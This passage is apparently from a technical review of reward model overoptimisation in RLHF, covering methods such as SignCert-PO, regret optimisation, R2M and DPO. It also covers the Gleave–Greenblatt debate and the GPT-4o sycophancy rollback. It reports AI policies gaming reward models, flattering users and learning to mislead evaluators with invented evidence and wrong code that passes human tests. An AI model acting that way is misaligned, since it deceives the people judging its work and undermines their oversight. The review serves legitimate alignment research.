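In the last row, the negative multiplier reverses the update, so a response that the reward model scored above average becomes less probable. SignCert-PO sets ε separately for each batch so that a fixed share of responses get a negative multiplier. In one set of experiments, that share was 40%.

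Dividing by the distance makes Δ depend only on how a response differs from the rest of its group. Δ is large when the response differs mainly in features that the last layer scores, and small when it differs mainly in features that the last layer ignores. In the second case, the reward model's score depends on a minor part of what makes the response unusual. If the reward model had firmly learned to reward padding, a padded answer would keep most of its advantage, so this method can miss the same kind of error that an ensemble misses.

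This derivation changes only the last layer's weights, because the same calculation for the whole network used too much memory. The researchers checked the shortcut by randomly changing all the reward model's parameters. Responses with a larger Δ kept the sign of their advantage more often, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The sign of their advantage also matched the sign under the gold reward more often.

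The main experiments trained small policies to summarise Reddit posts and to follow the instructions in AlpacaFarm, a public test set. The gold standard was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model for the policies with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. The table gives the percentage of each policy's answers that the gold standard rated above human-written ones. The ensemble combined three reward models and penalised disagreement among them.

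| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Dr.GRPO | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

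SignCert-PO helped most where ordinary training went badly wrong, as with the smallest Pythia model. It gained little where Dr.GRPO already worked well. With the smaller Qwen policy on summaries, it matched Dr.GRPO but did much worse than BSPO, which steers the policy away from unfamiliar responses and won 78.3% of comparisons. On AlpacaFarm, ordinary reinforcement learning left both policies worse than before. The larger policy trained with SignCert-PO ended only about 3 points above its starting point, which is within the variation between runs.

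The ensemble did worse than a single reward model on all four summary tests. Its members were smaller than the single model to keep the total size comparable, but larger members didn't help on the Pythia 1B test.

SignCert-PO added no measurable training time, because the reward model already computes the features it uses. With the Pythia 1B policy, a training step took 7.47 seconds, compared with 7.54 for Dr.GRPO. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, and with a very weak one (β = 0.001) the gold reward collapsed under both methods. In the Pythia 1B summarization test, SignCert-PO ended with a higher gold reward than Dr.GRPO had at its peak, so it did better than Dr.GRPO with perfectly timed early stopping. The benefit was largest when the reward model was trained on only 116,000 comparisons, and it shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

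### Why the worst case is too cautious a target

Distributionally robust optimisation, an older statistical method for dealing with an uncertain objective, chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible objective. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this makes a policy too cautious and that training should minimise the policy's worst-case regret instead. Regret is the difference between the reward a policy gets and the reward the best policy would have got under the same objective.

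The method defines which scores are plausible using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. Only average rewards matter to the policy, so the condition reduces to requiring that, for each prompt, the true scores differ from the reward model's by a total of at most δ across all responses.

Suppose the reward model gives responses A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0, and δ is 2. The true scores could be, for example, (0, 1, 0), (2, 3, 0) or (4, 1, 0). The table compares three policies.

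| Policy | Reward according to the reward model | Lowest possible reward | Highest possible regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| A 75%, B 25% | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| A 50%, B 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

A policy's worst-case reward always comes from lowering the score of the response it writes most often. The only way to limit this loss is to spread probability more evenly, so the 50–50 policy has the highest worst-case reward. However, it also has the highest regret. If A's true reward is 4 and B's is 1, always writing A would earn 4, while the 50–50 policy would earn 2.5.

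Regret is a less strict criterion because it counts a loss only if another policy would have avoided it. The 75–25 policy has the lowest possible maximum regret. Its regret is 0.75 whether A is worth less than the reward model predicts, A is worth more, or B is worth more.

In general, the maximum regret of a policy π is

δ + max( r(y) − δπ(y) ) − average reward

where r(y) is the reward model's score and the maximum runs over all responses y. A response contributes a high value of r(y) − δπ(y) if it has a high score but the policy rarely writes it. For the policy that always writes A, this value is 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so the policy should write B more often. At 75–25, the value is 0.5 for both A and B, and moving more probability to B would no longer help.

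δ controls how widely the policy spreads probability across the responses. As δ approaches zero, the policy that minimises regret produces only A. With δ = 6, it produces A 50% of the time, B 33% and C 17%. At the same δ, the policy with the best worst-case reward produces each a third of the time, so the reward model's ranking has no effect on it.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks responses correctly but scores them wrongly, minimising regret gives a true reward at least as high as maximising the worst-case reward does. This shows that minimising regret is less cautious, but not that it protects better against reward hacking. Overoptimisation happens where the ranking is wrong, and if the ranking were right, always choosing the top response would be better still.

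A language model has far too many possible responses to calculate this directly. The practical algorithm samples 16 responses per prompt and adds a bonus to their rewards before the usual GRPO update. The bonus is largest for responses with high scores and low probabilities. Spreading the bonus smoothly across the responses worked better than giving all of it to one. The researchers also let δ grow with the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, because the reward model probably becomes less reliable as the policy moves away.

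They tested the method on a Qwen policy with 0.5 billion parameters, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. The proxy and gold reward models were both small DeBERTa models, and they agreed on 85.7% of response pairs. The table gives each method's highest gain in gold reward, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Highest gain in gold reward |
| --- | --- |
| Regret, with a shared bonus and growing δ | 1.43 |
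| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Regret, with the bonus given to one response | 1.17 |
| Ensemble with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

Maximising the worst-case reward did much worse than ordinary GRPO, as expected from the argument. Using regret improved on GRPO by about 13%, but the version that gave the bonus to one response did worse than GRPO. The ensembles were at a disadvantage because their five members were small and mostly older language models, and Wang and colleagues fixed the weight of the disagreement penalty at 1.

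The methods all gave similar results with a larger proxy that agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs. The method needs no extra model to score responses, only a few calculations per group, and Wang and colleagues describe the overhead as negligible.

### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

SignCert-PO and regret optimisation leave the reward model unchanged, even though the policy may drift far from the responses that model was trained on. Retraining the whole reward model after every policy update would take a lot of compute. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which retrains only a small part of the reward model and gives the model information from inside the policy.

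This information is the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its last layer computes for each token. Huang and colleagues tested 200 responses and found that two preferred responses, or two rejected ones, had more similar hidden states than a preferred and a rejected response did. Responses with similar hidden states also tended to get similar scores from a reward model. Because the hidden states change as the policy trains, they may also help the reward model adjust to the policy's new behaviour.

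In each round of training, R2M works as follows:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt and passes its hidden states to the reward model.
2. A small attention module selects information from the hidden states and combines it with the reward model's own representation of the text. At first the reward model's representation has all the weight. Halfway through training, the two usually have equal weight.
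3. The reward model scores the responses, and the policy trains on the scores as usual.
4. For each prompt, R2M takes the responses with the highest and lowest scores and treats them as a new comparison. It trains the attention module and the scoring layer on these comparisons, and leaves the rest of the reward model unchanged.

The labels in the last step come from the reward model, so they contain no new information about what people want. If the reward model gives its top score to a padded answer, R2M trains it to prefer that answer even more strongly. Choosing the two extremes makes the labels more reliable than labels for random pairs, but it doesn't correct mistakenly high scores.

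R2M also adds a second term to the Bradley-Terry loss. This term rewards score patterns in which one response stands out from the rest. It is meant to widen the gaps between scores when a group's responses become very similar, but that explanation is doubtful. Like GRPO, the term first divides the scores by their standard deviation, so it can't reward wider gaps as such. It does seem to help, though the reason is unclear.

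Huang and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama policies on a public set of prompts, with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 as the starting reward model. The table shows the length-corrected win rate of the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge to compare responses. The baseline optimiser was RLOO, which compares each response's score with the average of the others in its group.

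| Training | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22.9% |
| RLOO | 28.4% |
| RLOO, reward model first trained on more comparisons | 30.5% |
| RLOO, only the scoring layer updated | 31.0% |
| R2M | 34.5% |
| R2M without the extra loss term | 32.3% |
| R2M with random noise instead of hidden states | 25.4% |
| R2M with an untrained attention module | 24.4% |

The results with noise suggest that the hidden states carry useful information, and those with the untrained module show that the reward model has to learn to use it. The R2M policy also wrote shorter answers than the RLOO policy (2,011 versus 2,186 on AlpacaEval's length measure), so padding doesn't explain its advantage. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the win rate rose from 21.9% to 24.8%. On Reddit summaries, a Pythia policy's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%.

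The reward model also improved, which is surprising because it trained on its own labels. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with preference labels from GPT-4, rose from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%.

The evidence that R2M prevents overoptimisation is weaker. The policies moved further from their starting point and earned higher rewards, but the reward model was changing at the same time, so a rise in reward is little evidence of better quality. Huang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the reward model's error that is lower with hidden states than without them. That doesn't guarantee a smaller error, and the part of the formula that grows as the policy's responses change is the same in both cases.

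R2M takes much less computation than retraining the whole reward model. The policy already computes the hidden states that R2M uses, and the researchers describe the additional time and memory as small. However, the reward model needs access to those hidden states, which may mean sending more data between machines.

### How the methods compare

The experiments used different policies, tasks and measures, so the gains in this table don't rank the methods.

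| Method | What it changes | Result | Added cost | Who or what judged the policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adv-RM | Reward model's training data | Policy kept improving for 2 to 3 times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF | Three times the GPU hours | Synthetic gold reward, AI judges and a reward model |
| WARM | Reward model's weights | Won 79.4% against a policy trained with a single reward model | Several reward models to train, one to run | AI judge |
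| Ensemble with a disagreement penalty | How scores combine | From 25.5 points below Dr.GRPO to 11.4 above | Several reward models to train and run | Synthetic gold reward |
| SignCert-PO | Weight of each response in an update | From 0.9 points below Dr.GRPO to 39 above | No measurable time | Synthetic gold reward |
| Regret optimisation | Bonus added to the reward | Peak gain of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO | A few calculations per group | Synthetic gold reward |
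| R2M | Part of the reward model, during training | 2.9 to 6.1 points above RLOO on AlpacaEval 2 | Small module to train each round | AI judges on the chat benchmarks |

In these tests, people judged only Adv-RM's attacks. Those judgements are good evidence that the three reward models had serious errors, but they don't show that people would prefer a policy trained with Adv-RM.

Synthetic gold rewards probably make the methods look better than they are, because the gold model may share the proxy's errors. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the two models came from the same family, and the proxy was trained on the gold model's labels.

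Researchers also used the gold reward to choose settings. The SignCert-PO researchers picked the settings for their own method and its competitors by win rate under the gold reward. Wang and colleagues used a stronger reward model to tune their settings and to estimate the initial size of δ. The difference between the two versions of regret optimisation shows that such settings matter a great deal. A developer training on real preferences has no gold reward and would have to pay people to compare the policies that different settings produce.

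## Fresh human labels and the dispute over whether reward models must be robust

Developers can use human comparisons of a trained policy's responses to improve the reward model as well as to evaluate the policy. In iterated RLHF, they add these comparisons to the reward model's training data, retrain the reward model, and then train the policy again. If the policy pads its answers because the reward model overrates length, labelers will see many padded answers and can rank them lower. The retrained reward model should then give padded answers lower scores.

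OpenAI made little use of this loop for InstructGPT, whose comparisons came mostly from supervised models.

### Weekly updates at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues repeated the loop roughly once a week for about five weeks. Their reward models were less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of high-scoring responses in the training data. A policy trained to get high scores is a good source of such responses.

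Crowdworkers talked to the latest policies and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. The researchers added these choices to their earlier data, trained a new reward model, and used it to train a new policy rather than continuing to train the previous one. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, which would also make the new comparisons less varied, so the researchers had crowdworkers talk to a mix of policies from different rounds and points in training.

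Most of the data still came from other sources:

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies from the weekly loop | 22,000 | 0 |

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained with the weekly data to those trained without it. But the newer policies were also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings, so Bai and colleagues then trained two policies for helpfulness with the same settings and the same number of comparisons. One used 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on all three sources.

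The gain therefore didn't come only from having more data. Some of it may have come from best-of-n sampling, which produced a third of the second policy's comparisons, rather than from the weekly loop. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their crowdworkers got better during the project, in which case the later labels may have been more accurate.

### The case that exploitation will outpace correction

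*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by Adam Gleave and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR AI, argues that fresh labels may not be enough. Many plans for making AI safe use a helper AI system to train or check a main one. In RLHF, the reward model is the helper and the policy is the main system. The policy is trained to get high scores from the reward model, so training rewards it for exploiting any error that raises its score. By contrast, the essay argues, a model trained to imitate examples has little incentive to exploit a helper but is limited to roughly human performance.

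Gleave and colleagues' best guess is that a moderately well-resourced adversary can exploit every current machine learning system that does a non-trivial task. In 2013, researchers first described how tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and nearly a decade of work on defences had only partly solved the problem. One of the best defences guaranteed correct answers on 77.8% of images for very small changes, but on only 54.6% for slightly larger changes that people still couldn't see. Defences also tend to lower accuracy on unaltered images, much as Wu and colleagues' training on paraphrases lowered a reward model's accuracy on the original text.

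Highly capable systems can still be fooled. Gleave and his co-workers showed this with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. They trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. This experiment is a closer parallel to RLHF than the work on images, because the opponent learned by reinforcement learning to exploit another network's mistakes. But the researchers were deliberately looking for weaknesses, while an RLHF policy starts from a model that already writes sensible text and can often raise its score by writing better answers.

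The essay accepts that human feedback during training can reduce reward hacking, but warns that the policy may find new errors faster than people can correct them, or may learn to fool people too.

### The reply that robustness is a matter of label efficiency

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with Gleave in an online discussion in 2023. He argued that RLHF with regular human feedback only needs a reward model that is accurate, on average, for the responses the current policy writes, not one that withstands every possible attack. Each batch of labels makes the reward model accurate enough for the policy to improve a little further, and the next batch covers the responses that the improved policy writes. It doesn't matter if the reward model would give a high score to some bizarre text, as long as the policy doesn't write such text before the next update.

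On this view, a reward model that is easy to exploit just needs more frequent updates, so poor robustness amounts to poor sample efficiency (needing many labels for a given improvement). Greenblatt thought that larger models were becoming more sample-efficient and that companies had strong commercial reasons to continue the trend. He also pointed out that direct preference optimisation doesn't train a separate reward model.

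Gleave agreed that the policy is what ultimately matters, and that keeping people involved makes RLHF fail more gracefully than training on a fixed set of comparisons. But he thought this could require an enormous number of labels, depending on how well each correction generalises.

Suppose a policy can raise its score with any of 20 bad habits, such as flattery or needless tables. If correcting a habit in a few responses teaches the reward model to recognise it everywhere, the developer needs 20 sets of corrections. If the reward model has to learn every combination of habits separately, the developer needs about a million (2²⁰). In that case, Gleave said, people might as well score the policy's responses directly. He noted that explicit adversarial training, in which researchers search for a model's errors and train on them, had made models more robust but still left them vulnerable. He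 saw no reason why the corrections in RLHF, a less direct form of adversarial training, should work better.

Gleave's main example was a policy that has to become much better than people at some task. InstructGPT's training mostly brought out abilities that GPT-3 already had, which may require little reinforcement learning. Teaching a new ability could take far more, and Gleave expected the policy to start exploiting the reward model during that training. Greenblatt replied that developers could easily avoid this by collecting human labels while the policy trains, as they already did. Gleave expected them to do so but doubted that people could label enough responses in time.

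Both men also said the KL penalty might keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, though in Gao and colleagues' experiments it did no better than stopping training early.

### Whether a rewarded mistake leaves a mark

Gleave's deepest concern was that correcting the reward model might not undo what the policy had already learned. If training rewards a policy for misleading answers, it may strengthen some part of the network that works against what the developers want. Lowering the reward for those answers later might remove that part, or train it to produce misleading answers that are harder to catch.

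Greenblatt didn't see why exploiting a reward model would be dangerous. He expected it to make a policy somewhat less useful, and thought developers would notice early because a policy doesn't have to be very clever to do it. He and Gleave also used the term "reward hacking" differently. Gleave meant fooling the reward model, while Greenblatt mostly meant fooling the people who judge the results, which he considered a more serious problem.

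To avoid lasting effects, Gleave suggested going back to an earlier version of the policy after each round of labeling:

1. Save the current policy and train it against the current reward model.
2. Have people judge the trained policy's responses, and update the reward model.
3. Discard the trained policy and go back to the saved one.
4. Repeat the training with the new reward model, and continue to the next stage once people approve of the results.

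The policy the developer keeps should then never have earned reward for behaviour that people rejected. This takes more labels and computation. If people reject the first two attempts at a stage and approve the third, the stage takes three times as much of both as it would have if they had approved the first. Gleave thought this increase would be a useful measure of how much harm poor robustness does. Greenblatt asked what safety benefit there would be beyond needing fewer labels, since he didn't think the discarded behaviour was dangerous.

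Bai and colleagues had already done something similar for a different purpose. They trained a new policy in every round, so bad behavior could carry over only through the data or the reward model. Gleave's version discards less training because it goes back only to the last approved policy.

### What would decide between them

Who is right depends mostly on how many fresh labels a developer needs to keep a reward model accurate on the policy's own responses, and how that number changes as policies become more capable. If the number stays manageable, Greenblatt is right that poor robustness mainly costs money, but if it grows faster than people can label, Gleave is right that policies will exploit the reward model's errors faster than developers can correct them.

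A laboratory could measure this directly by counting the labels needed after each round to bring the reward model's accuracy on the newest responses back to a fixed level, then repeating the experiment with larger policies and harder tasks. To test for lasting effects, it could take one policy that had earned reward for an exploit and one that never had, train both against the same corrected reward model, and compare them.

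*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) compared another round of training on fresh data with training on a larger set of existing comparisons. The fresh data gave a much better trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence.

The strongest evidence for label efficiency comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026). Their algorithm updates the reward model and the policy continually as new preference labels arrive. It uses the reward model's estimates of its own uncertainty to select the most informative responses to compare. It also adds a small positive amount to every reward signal. With Gemma models, this method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of ordinary RLHF on a fixed set of 200,000.

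By extrapolation, the researchers expect the advantage to grow, with a million labels matching a billion used in the ordinary way. A thousandfold reduction in labels wouldn't mean a similar gain in quality. Under the √(ln M) rule that Aouad and colleagues proposed, going from a million comparisons to a billion raises the achievable gain by only about 22%, ignoring constants. But the measured tenfold reduction still supports Greenblatt's case, since it lets the same labelers keep up with a policy that changes much faster.

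*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) offers evidence for both sides. The study repeated the loop on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback, and varied how data carried over between rounds, which reward model supplied the reward, and where each new policy started. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, as Greenblatt would expect. The policy also improved less with each round.

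Starting each new policy from the base policy was robust but limited how far optimisation could go. Policies that started elsewhere often failed to recover from overoptimisation in early rounds, even though the reward model had improved. This supports Gleave's view that a rewarded mistake can persist after the reward model is corrected, and it strengthens the case for his rollback proposal. It doesn't show that the persistent mistakes are dangerous or that they become harder to detect.

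Adversarial training of reward models also worked better than Gleave's comparison with image classifiers might suggest. After two rounds of retraining, Bukharin and colleagues could no longer find errors with their search, so the corrections must have generalised to some extent, at least for errors that a second reward model didn't share.

On balance, the evidence favours Greenblatt's view for policies like today's chat assistants, at least on the number of labels. It doesn't settle Gleave's harder case, in which a policy learns to do things its labelers can't, so the labels might be wrong as well as scarce.

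### Errors that people share with the reward model

Greenblatt's argument depends on people recognising bad responses. If they don't, more labels only reinforce the same mistake in the reward model. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the crowdworkers still often chose replies with web links that didn't work, which they could have discovered by clicking. A reward model trained on these choices is likely to reward made-up links, and so is the one trained in the next round.

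Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes such mistakes more common. They chose two tasks whose answers they could check independently. In the first, a policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

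The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments on this kind of task, made without a time limit. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots.

The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they instead gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They chose this substitute because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The substitute agreed with people's verdicts (correlation 0.59) almost as well as people agreed with one another (0.63), and better than the programs' actual correctness did (0.49).

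Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people experienced in careful reading and 10 students with Python experience. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an answer came from the policy before or after RLHF.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | Programming |
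| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in answers that people judged correct | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| People's error rate, before → after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people judged correct, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of more answers after RLHF, but hardly more of the answers were correct. With the task-specific reward model, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. The last row covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions the policy could answer don't distort it.

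That row also shows why relabeling might not help. Readers rejected most of the wrong answers before RLHF but accepted about two thirds of them afterwards. If the developer had collected new labels under the same conditions, a reward model that learned the majority's judgments would have scored most of those wrong answers as correct.

Readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the results. The error rate rose for at least 71% of the evaluators in each experiment. When the researchers used actual correctness as the reward, the policy became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seem to be responsible.

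RLHF had made mistakes in the policy's answers harder to spot. Before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterward, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence more convincing. One answer about the economics of scientific publishing supported its claim with made-up quotations full of precise figures.

After RLHF, the programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so people relied more on tests. Wrong programs from before RLHF usually failed the first test a person wrote, while some from after RLHF passed every test the person wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier policy's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, yet people found it easier to reject.

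Wen and colleagues also tried to detect incorrect programs from the policy's internal activity. They adapted a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own policy.

The experiment is limited evidence about iterated RLHF because it had only one round of training and no relabeling, so it didn't test whether fresh labels would have helped or hurt. The programming reward was also a fixed rule, not a learned reward model. In addition, the experiment imposed time limits, while the benchmark's correct answers to the reading questions came from three to five people who had none. People can therefore get these questions right under better conditions, and a developer who paid for slower, more careful labels could probably correct many of the errors. Such labels would help less with tasks where even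 careful experts can't tell which answer is right.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered and agreed with users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

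By then, OpenAI trained its policies on a combination of reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the responses. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI initially judged that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback had probably increased the flattery because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

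A small change in weights can be enough for this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user signal gives them 0.5 and 1.0. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.90 to 0.68. If each signal has half the weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.75. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's post doesn't give the real weights.)

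The results of OpenAI's automated tests mostly looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. The small number of users who tried the new model also seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

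This case counts against the idea that fresh human feedback will correct a policy. In the trial, real users judged the new policy's own responses, and their judgements supported the release. More feedback of the same kind would probably have supported it too.

Unlike Wen and colleagues' evaluators, people could see the problem once they looked for it. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday early use, including user feedback, had made it clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. A person who enjoys a flattering answer may still object to a model that flatters everyone, but a thumbs-up button records only a rating of that answer. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes, so the exact cause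 is uncertain.

OpenAI responded mainly by changing how it decides whether to release a model. It added tests for flattery and said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even if user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some models before release.

OpenAI's plans for training were less specific. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may be a better standard, but it is harder to turn into a reward than an immediate rating, because the results of bad advice may take months to appear and are difficult to trace to one response.

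## Direct preference optimisation, AI judges and checkable answers as replacements

Developers might try to avoid the problems of optimising against a reward model by training without one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Another option is to use an AI judge, a language model that assesses responses according to written instructions. For some tasks, such as mathematics problems with a known answer, an ordinary program can check the result. Of the three methods, only checking with a program avoids a learned evaluator entirely, and it works for a limited range of tasks.

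### From the best policy to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solved for the reward, it is

r(y) = β ln( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z

RLHF starts with a reward and searches for the best policy, π*. DPO uses the formula for π* in reverse, treating any policy as the best one for some reward and solving for that reward. The solution includes Z, a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which has far too many terms to compute.

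The Bradley-Terry model, however, needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels. If a labeler chose A over B, the difference is

r(A) − r(B) = β ln( π*(A) / π_ref(A) ) − β ln( π*(B) / π_ref(B) )

The reward-model loss is −ln σ( r(A) − r(B) ), where σ(z) is short for 1 / (1 + e^−z). Substituting the difference, and writing π for the policy in training instead of the unknown π*, gives the DPO loss:

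loss = −ln σ( β ln( π(A) / π_ref(A) ) − β ln( π(B) / π_ref(B) ) )

This loss is easy to compute from the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to the two responses. It requires no separate reward model, value function or sampling of new responses. The quantity β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) is called the implicit reward.

In the moon-landing example, if β is 0.1 and the reference policy gives the explanation and the list of requests a probability of 0.5 each, the loss starts at 0.69. If training moves the policy to 0.9 and 0.1, the log-ratios are 0.59 and −1.61, so the implicit rewards differ by 0.1 × 2.20, or 0.22. This implies a 55% chance that a labeler prefers the explanation, and the loss falls to 0.59. If 73% of labelers actually prefer the explanation, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 1, which requires the policy to favor the explanation by odds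 of about 22,000 to 1. PPO would move toward the same odds if a reward model scored the explanation one point higher than the list.

Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. As in reward-model training, the update's strength is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the rejected response being the better one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

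Rafailov et al. also prove that for any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, some policy has that function as its implicit reward, apart from a constant for each prompt that affects neither preferences nor the best policy. DPO can therefore represent any reward function that a separate reward model could, including a mistaken one.

### How well DPO worked at first

DPO learns from people's comparisons of responses, usually a fixed set. The policy samples no responses during training, so the signal is not dense in the sense of covering every sampled response. The implicit reward splits into one term per token, but the comparisons constrain only the totals for whole responses.

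DPO matched or beat PPO in the original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. On film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%.

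The dialogue test is weaker evidence about PPO because the researchers compared DPO with a rough stand-in, best-of-128 sampling. They had tried a publicly available PPO model, but no prompt or setting they tested made it do better than the base model. DPO did about as well as best-of-128 sampling, or better. The researchers also noticed a slight decline in quality late in DPO training and asked whether it was a form of overoptimisation.

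### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β to vary the KL divergence. A version of GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries of 256 new posts with those in the dataset, with the two summaries in each pair shown in random order.

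They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. The three differ only in the loss they apply to the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses.

| Gap in implicit reward | DPO, −ln σ(gap) | IPO, (gap − 1)² | SLiC, max(0, 1 − gap) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 4 | 0 |

When each pair has a single label, widening the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses always lowers the DPO loss a little, so the loss never reaches a minimum. The SLiC loss stops falling once the gap reaches 1, and the IPO loss rises if the gap goes above 1.

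With all three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. Models with a weak KL constraint usually did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. IPO declined the least, and its largest model showed little or no decline. SLiC did about as badly as DPO, so the decline can't be fully explained by DPO's loss rewarding wider gaps without limit.

Larger models deteriorated less, while the smallest began to deteriorate almost immediately. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' experiments, in which a larger reward model helped and a larger policy made little difference to the position of the peak. Here the policy and the implicit reward model are the same network, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model.

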